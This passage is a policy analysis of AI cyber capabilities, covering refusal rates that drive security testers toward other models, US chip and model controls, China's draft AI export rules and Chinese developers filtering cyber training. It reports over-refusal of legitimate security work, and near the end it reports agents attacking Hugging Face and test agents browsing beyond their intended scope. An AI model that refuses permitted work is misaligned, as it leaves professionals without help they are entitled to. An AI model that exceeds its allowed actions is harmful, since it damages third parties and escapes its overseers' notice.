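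Neither company has published how many of the flaws its users found had been fixed on most customers' machines by 25 August, when GLM-5.3 came out. That figure would be the best test of the claim. Restricted access clearly gave some defenders an early start, and their repairs probably prevented some attacks, but there is too little public evidence to say how many.

Disclosure also puts anyone who is slow to install fixes at risk, because attackers can work from published fixes, as models do on ExploitBench. If defenders publish thousands of fixes and their customers delay installing them, attackers using an open model released soon afterwards will have more known flaws to exploit.

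### Whether restrictions send users to Chinese models

After Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2 in July, fear spread that refusals would drive customers to Chinese models. Reuters reported this fear in an article carried by CNA, but gave no count of customers who had left. Hugging Face soon joined OpenAI's trusted-access programme, so even the best-known case is not a permanent switch.

Vercel's data show a large shift towards Chinese models, but cyber refusals seem to have had little to do with it. Google's share of tokens fell from nearly 40% in April to 11% in July, while DeepSeek's rose from under 1% to a quarter. The change was concentrated in consumer work such as personal assistants, where people seldom ask for exploits. Price is a much simpler explanation, since DeepSeek's V4 Flash cost about a sixteenth of the average per token on Vercel's service.

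Anthropic restricted cyber work at least as visibly as Google did, yet it kept about 65% of spending on Vercel's service in July. Ramp's lead economist also found that the growth of open models had not yet reduced spending on OpenAI or Anthropic. Security teams could still have switched without noticeably changing these totals. LeoDex's *Anthropic launches Claude Mythos 5 for cybersecurity, Fable 5 for public*, a second-hand report, says Fable 5 reroutes fewer than 5% of sessions, a figure that includes sessions about biology and chemistry. If everyone in the rerouted sessions left for GLM-5.2, total spending on Anthropic might barely change.

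Vercel describes the demand for Kimi K3 as "new rather than diverted", citing only a slight fall in use of Moonshot's older models. That shows K3 did not simply replace earlier Kimi models, but some of its users could still have switched from American models such as Claude or GPT.

The complete shutdown of Fable 5 in June is a weak test of whether restrictions push customers to Chinese models, because the model had been public for only about three days. When it returned on 1 July, its daily use went back almost exactly to the earlier level, but nine in ten of the teams using it were new. This doesn't mean that the original customers had switched to Chinese models, since most of Fable 5's eventual customers had not had time to try it before the shutdown.

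Price also explains the named business cases better than refusals of security work do. Thomson Reuters's technology chief said specialising a strong open model can give good results at lower cost. Harvey wanted a model it could train for legal work, and says Tenet beat Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on complex legal tasks. Neither company's reported reasons included such refusals.

Refusals are a more plausible reason than price for professional security testers to choose Chinese models. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of OpenAI's advanced requests, while GLM-5.2 refused none of the exploit tasks CAISI gave it. A tester without approval therefore has a good reason to use GLM-5.2 even if the two models cost the same.

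Vercel could separate the effect of refusals from the effect of price by tracking security teams that apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access. Approval removes many refusals without making Claude cheaper, and teams still waiting for approval provide a comparison group. Suppose Chinese models' share of tokens fell from 40% to 25% among approved teams and from 40% to 35% among waiting teams. If the two groups were otherwise alike, refusals would account for about ten percentage points of the approved teams' earlier use of Chinese models.

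## Export controls and bans on foreign models

Governments have restricted AI models as well as the chips that train them. When a restriction has a known start date, one can compare what developers and users did before and after it. This is only a rough test of its effects, because AI changes so quickly that most things would have changed anyway. The United States has mostly controlled chips, though for almost three weeks in June 2026 it also limited who could use two American models. In October China proposed controls on exporting models, and several Chinese developers have recently released models with reduced hacking ability.

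### American chip controls

The US Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later (Shivam, 2026, *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*). Four years after the first restrictions, Chinese developers still have less computing power than their American competitors, probably partly because of these controls. ChinaTalk attributes some of the Chinese developers' design choices to the shortage.

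Yet Chinese models came closer to the frontier in cyber capability while the controls were in force. UK AISI estimates that open models released since late 2025 trail the frontier by two or three months less than earlier ones did. This doesn't prove that the controls failed, because the lag might have been even shorter without them. But developers can make up for some of the missing chips with more efficient designs and distillation.

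The shortage is also one reason Chinese companies publish weights. A control that makes a Chinese model slightly less capable may therefore have the unwelcome side effect of making its developer more likely to publish the weights. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

Chinese companies could also get around the limits by renting chips in other countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to prevent this. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China or certain other countries.

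The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. NVIDIA's H100, an older but still common AI chip, rates about 15,800, so the limit corresponds to

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

If they run at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s perform about 3 × 10^17 operations per second. A training run of 2 × 10^25 operations, roughly the size of the largest Chinese ones, would take them

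2 × 10^25 / (3 × 10^17) ≈ 6.7 × 10^7 seconds

or a little over two years. A data centre below the limit is therefore of little use for training a frontier model from scratch. It could still serve a model to customers or do some of the later training that refines one. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 much better at exploits by expanding those later stages, though it may have used far more chips than this.

A company can't avoid the limit by dividing the chips between connected sites, because the rule counts linked data centres together. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can also need authorisation if their owner begins renting them to Chinese companies. Enforcement depends heavily on exporters finding out who a data centre's customers are. The rule is too recent for a before-and-after comparison, because any model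 it delays would not have been due for release for months.

### The weights rule and the order on Fable 5

The United States has also tried to control models directly. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule. ChinaTalk dates the rule's end to that month, but according to Holland & Knight, the formal repeal came with the new chip rule in November 2026.

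The announcement came just before companies had to start complying, so the weights control provides no evidence of what such controls achieve. It exempted published weights, so it would not have affected models such as gpt-oss. Its main use would have been to stop companies from moving unpublished weights to data centres in countries the US government did not trust.

The restriction on Anthropic took effect. On 12 June 2026, about three days after Fable 5 became public, the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to restrict access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Shivam. Accounts differ on how formal this was. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, the department cited national security and "asked" Anthropic to bar foreign nationals. Shenzhen's Commerce Development Promotion Centre (2026) listed the restriction as a ban on foreign users in its weekly bulletin on trade measures,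 and its 6 July bulletin listed the withdrawal of an export control order.

Anthropic seems to have treated it as binding, because the company switched both models off for everyone. One likely reason for the full shutdown is that a rule about foreign nationals also covers foreigners living in the United States. Online providers can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from, but they seldom know the customer's citizenship.

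This was fairly conclusive evidence that a government can stop remote use of a closed model. Customers lost access quickly, though the order also cut off Americans, including people using the models for defence. If Anthropic had published Fable's weights, the same order could have shut down the company's own service but could not have stopped anyone from running a copy.

It is less clear whether the order made anyone safer. Fable 5 had been public so briefly before the order that there is no useful record of misuse to compare with the period after its return on 1 July. Reuters reported that the department later lifted the restrictions, but gave no reason. If Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards in exchange, the order had a lasting benefit. If officials decided that it cost too much or could not work as written, the main result was an interruption for customers. The public evidence doesn't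 show which happened.

### American limits on using Chinese models

American companies can generally use Chinese models. For example, Z.ai sells its models through Amazon's cloud, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The clearest limits apply to government. Texas and New York barred DeepSeek from state government devices in early 2025, and the defence authorisation law for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

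The effect of such a ban depends on whether it covers the app or the model's weights. A ban on DeepSeek's app keeps officials from sending prompts to servers in China, but may still let them run the same weights on an American server. A ban on the weights would also protect against political slant and hidden behaviour, but it would be harder to enforce, because a government office may not know which model its software supplier started from. For instance, a law department that bought Harvey's Tenet would be using a model built on Kimi K3.

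The Commerce Department could try to prohibit Chinese models in private business too, as it did with Kaspersky's antivirus software. Fewer American companies would then be exposed to a flaw in a Chinese model. But the ban would do almost nothing to prevent misuse, since attackers would ignore it, and it could deprive defenders of tools such as the copy of GLM-5.2 that Hugging Face used in July.

### China's draft export rules

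On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires permission. CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) translates an earlier edition, which added several technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. China has also used the catalogue in disputes with Washington, adding algorithms to it in 2020 after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its owner sold the American business.

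The draft bans six AI technologies and requires licences for the other 17, according to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. The table, based on Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), lists the entries most relevant to model safety.

| Subject | Proposed ban | Proposed licence requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | AI that generates malicious code or alters it to evade detection, meets set thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | AI-assisted discovery of software flaws above set benchmarks |
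| Training data | Models trained on China's "core data" | Models trained on "important data", with some exceptions |
| Agents | High-performance agents used in highly sensitive systems | Planning, tool use and cooperation between agents above set levels |
| Large models in general | None | Weights, source code, architecture and other core technology above any of three thresholds |

Under the draft, a large model would need a licence if its training used at least 10^26 operations, if it has at least two trillion parameters, or if it ranks in the world's top ten at the time of export. The Straits Times article implies a narrower rule, in which the size and ranking tests apply only to models trained on important data. Akin lists the training-data test separately from the three thresholds, so on Akin's reading, a developer can't avoid the thresholds by leaving important data out.

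The ranking test is the vaguest. According to ChinaTalk, the ranking can be based on overall performance, particular skills, worldwide use, safety or training efficiency, and the draft does not name a body to do it. Chinese models already fill most of OpenRouter's top ten, so popularity alone could bring several models under the rule. A developer could also need a licence because its model was among the world's ten safest, while the developer of a more dangerous model outside every top ten would not. That makes little sense as protection against misuse, but more if part of the aim is to protect a commercial lead.

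MOFCOM says it wants to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and the proposed ban on malicious code fits that aim. Charles Li of the security company TeamT5 told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees advanced cyber capabilities as strategic assets. Beijing probably has both motives, since the same package covers solar panels and chip design.

### Exemptions and registration

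How a foreign customer gets a model matters as much as what the model can do. Jincheng Tongda & Neal distinguishes four ways in which a restricted large model could reach users abroad:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| A foreign customer uses an app, website or API run from China | Not controlled as an export |
| A Chinese company runs the model in its own cloud abroad | An export, but eligible for an automatic licence |
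| A foreign customer receives the weights | An export that needs a licence |
| A lightweight version runs on a phone or similar device | Outside the controls |

The draft therefore favours services run from China over releasing model weights to foreigners. This lowers the risk of misuse but is worse for confidentiality. A Chicago company that now downloads Chinese models to keep its prompts private might have to choose between an older model and a service that runs on Chinese servers.

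Technology already in the public domain is exempt, even if one of the AI bans would otherwise cover it. The exemption protects existing open-weight models but does not obviously cover publishing a new one, since its weights are not yet public. MOFCOM has proposed a quicker procedure for such releases. Shivam, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that a ministry spokesperson promised immediate clearance on filing, while ASPI's Alex Colville said it was unclear what this would mean in practice.

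The draft does not specify whether MOFCOM can refuse an open release, or delay a filing while officials test the weights. Such a power could make the rule one of the few legal checks on open release anywhere. If MOFCOM approves every open release as soon as a company files, the rule will give Beijing a list of new models but won't keep any of them from foreign attackers.

Since 16 October, an interim rule has required companies to register exports of the listed technologies beforehand, including exports that were already under way. The rule covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad and transferring control of it to a foreign owner. ChinaTalk connects the inclusion of transfers of control to Manus, an AI agent start-up that had moved from China to Singapore and agreed to a sale to Meta. Beijing then forced the companies to reverse the sale.

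The registration form also covers exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial news service 财联社, supports that reading. It says MiniMax's registration covers some recent and forthcoming models, for both open release and licensing abroad.

DeepSeek and MiniMax completed the registration process within a week of the draft, according to a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026) calls this approval, but Jincheng Tongda & Neal stresses that registration is not the same as an export licence. Registration lets the government see what is leaving the country. The speed suggests that officials did not examine the models closely for dangerous capabilities,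 though they may have known about them already.

Public comments closed on 15 November. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, still described the changes as a proposal. The firm may have written the article earlier, but there was no sign of a final rule by then. Until one takes effect, companies must register but do not need the proposed licences.

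### Kimi K3 and smaller models under the draft

Kimi K3 is well above the proposed size limit, but Moonshot had already released the full weights, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reported. The exemption for public technology therefore applies, and refusing Moonshot a licence now would have no effect.

Kimi K3.1 Pro is a better test of the draft rule. Moonshot puts it in the three-trillion-parameter class and planned to publish its weights by 4 November, after the registration duty began. If the draft had been final, Moonshot would have needed a licence, perhaps an automatic one. The weights will probably count as public technology if the final rule keeps the same exemption. ChinaTalk points out that this gives companies a reason to publish large models before the rule takes effect, so the draft could speed up the releases it is meant to control in the short term.

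Smaller models can be just as dangerous. Tencent's Hy4 preview, published on 28 August, has 770 billion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at a time (Tencent, 2026). If a developer trained a new model of that size to write exploits as well as GLM-5.3 does, it would have far fewer than two trillion parameters and would probably take fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

The developer might still need a licence under the entry on finding software flaws, or because the model ranked in the top ten for a particular skill. The outright ban is harder to apply because, although the model could presumably write malicious code, its developer would be selling it as a programming assistant. Jincheng Tongda & Neal thinks it may matter whether a product is specifically or mainly meant for sensitive settings such as defence. If MOFCOM adopts that approach, the ban would cover purpose-built attack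 tools much more clearly than general models that are good at hacking.

Parameter count is a poor measure of hacking skill. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 far outscored Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, yet ChinaTalk reports that no Z.ai model has reached two trillion parameters. The size threshold would therefore cover Kimi K3 but miss GLM-5.3, which is better at hacking. For cyber risk, the cyber entries and their benchmarks matter much more than the parameter count, which attracted most of the attention.

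### What Chinese developers changed

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on 24 October, eight days after the draft. It said it had removed cyber-related data from the model's training text and from its reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated tasks on which the model practises. The company kept the model's general programming skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that K3.1 Pro scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own cyber test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

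The reduction is modest. If the score is the share of tasks completed, the filtered model fails 19% of tasks instead of 9.5%, and still completes about four in five. Moonshot also said that K3.1 Pro did better than K3, so an attacker who switches to it gains some ability, though less than the unfiltered model would have given them.

Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". That frontier includes closed American models, so Moonshot could publish a model nearly as good at hacking as the best of them without breaking this promise, even if no earlier open model had come close.

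Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, infers that the model has the same base as K3 and differs mainly in later training. If so, it may retain much of what K3 had learned about hacking despite the filtering, which would make the missing skill easier to restore.

Tencent released Hy4 on 4 November with similar limits. It trained the model on defensive cyber work, such as finding and fixing flaws, but not on exploit development, reverse engineering or penetration testing, according to Sunil and Baptista's Reuters article, *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data*. Defensive and offensive work overlap, because attackers also need to find flaws. Sunil and Baptista add that Tencent's own specialists found no sign of a higher risk, and that the company planned to publish the weights later with a report on its safety tests.

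Two other companies changed how they released models rather than what the models could do. Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen private, which is the strongest protection of the four against an attacker who wants to remove a model's refusals. Alibaba may also have had commercial reasons. Before publishing GLM-5.3's weights in August, Z.ai reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about flaws the model had found. That gave some defenders a short head start but did not make the published model much safer.

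No independent test of the cuts in Hy4 or K3.1 Pro appears to be public. Running ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro would be useful, since UK AISI and CAISI have already measured K3. But this would only show how much the new model had changed overall. To isolate the effect of the filtering, testers would also need the unfiltered version, which only Moonshot has.

### Whether the draft caused the changes

The government's proposal may not have caused the reductions. Ding and Anderson report that the reductions followed the proposal, but the order of events is more complicated than that.

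| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| First half | Chinese ministries prepare the revision and consult industry |
| July | Reuters reports official discussions |
| 14 to 25 August | Z.ai holds back GLM-5.3's weights for a security review |
| 16 October | MOFCOM publishes the draft |
| 24 October | Moonshot announces K3.1 Pro |
| 4 November | Tencent releases Hy4 |

Z.ai's review came two months before the draft, so publication of the draft cannot have caused it. Moonshot had eight days after publication, and a company is very unlikely to filter its training data, train a model of this size, test it and prepare a launch in that time. Moonshot must have decided on most of this before then, and the same is probably true of Tencent, which had nineteen days.

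The companies could still have acted because they expected the rule. According to the state-linked account quoted by The Business Times, officials had been working on the revision since the first half of the year and had taken comments from industry. Large developers such as Tencent and Moonshot may well have known roughly what the rule would contain. If they did, a simple comparison of models released before and after 16 October would understate the government's influence.

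There were other reasons to be careful. American companies had been restricting their most capable cyber models since April, and breaches involving OpenAI and Anthropic models made the danger obvious over the summer. In October, Tencent disclosed that agents it used to test other companies' models had browsed the web in unintended ways. Researchers said that agents linked to Tencent Cloud had sought information from Amap, Alibaba's map service. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, has said that models' cyber ability, and soon their biological ability, will reach a point where they can do real harm.

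The details of the cuts give mixed evidence on whether regulation prompted them. Removing cyber skills could help a company avoid the draft's entries on malicious code and vulnerability discovery. But Tencent also tried to limit help with harmful biology, which the draft's AI entries don't address. And K3.1 Pro remains far above two trillion parameters, so it would still have needed a licence after Moonshot's cuts. The proposal probably reinforced a change that had already begun, and may have persuaded some companies to announce it more prominently.

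How Chinese developers respond to the final rule could be more informative. If Beijing drops the cyber entries and they keep filtering their data, fear of the export rule was probably not their main reason for filtering, but it probably was if they stop. A similar trend among American open-weight models would also suggest a cause that both countries share.

### What each control can stop

The controls act at different points between training a model and using it in an attack, and none of them covers the whole distance.

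| Control | Training | Download | Remote use | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip rules | Slow it in China | No effect on published weights | May limit Chinese services that rent chips abroad | No direct effect |
| June order on Anthropic | No direct effect | Not needed, as the weights were private | Stopped it | May hinder distillation while in force |
| US bans on DeepSeek in government | No effect | Only on government systems | Only on government systems | No effect |
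| China's draft | No direct effect | Could stop or delay new releases | Allows it | No effect on copies already public |
| Cuts to cyber training | Leave some skills out | Each copy is less capable | The service is less capable | Someone with the weights may restore the skills |

The June order cut foreigners off from an American service, while China's draft rule would let foreigners use Chinese services but control their access to the weights. A Brazilian bank could therefore be more likely to lose service through government action if it uses an American model, and find it harder to run the model privately if it uses a Chinese one.

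Chip controls are the only measure in the table that could delay the development of a dangerous capability in China. They work slowly, and Washington cannot easily tell which models they prevented. A control on weights can work immediately, but only if it applies before the weights are published. Moonshot released K3's weights less than two weeks after launching the model, so officials would have had very little time to test it first unless the law let them hold back the weights.

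Neither approach helps much once an attack has begun. For that, the two governments have been setting up a way to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to Reuters' report on the draft. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the company initially suspected China. A prompt message from Washington could correct a mistake like that before it affected relations between the governments. But a government can't report an incident that the developer hasn't noticed, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were probably responsible.
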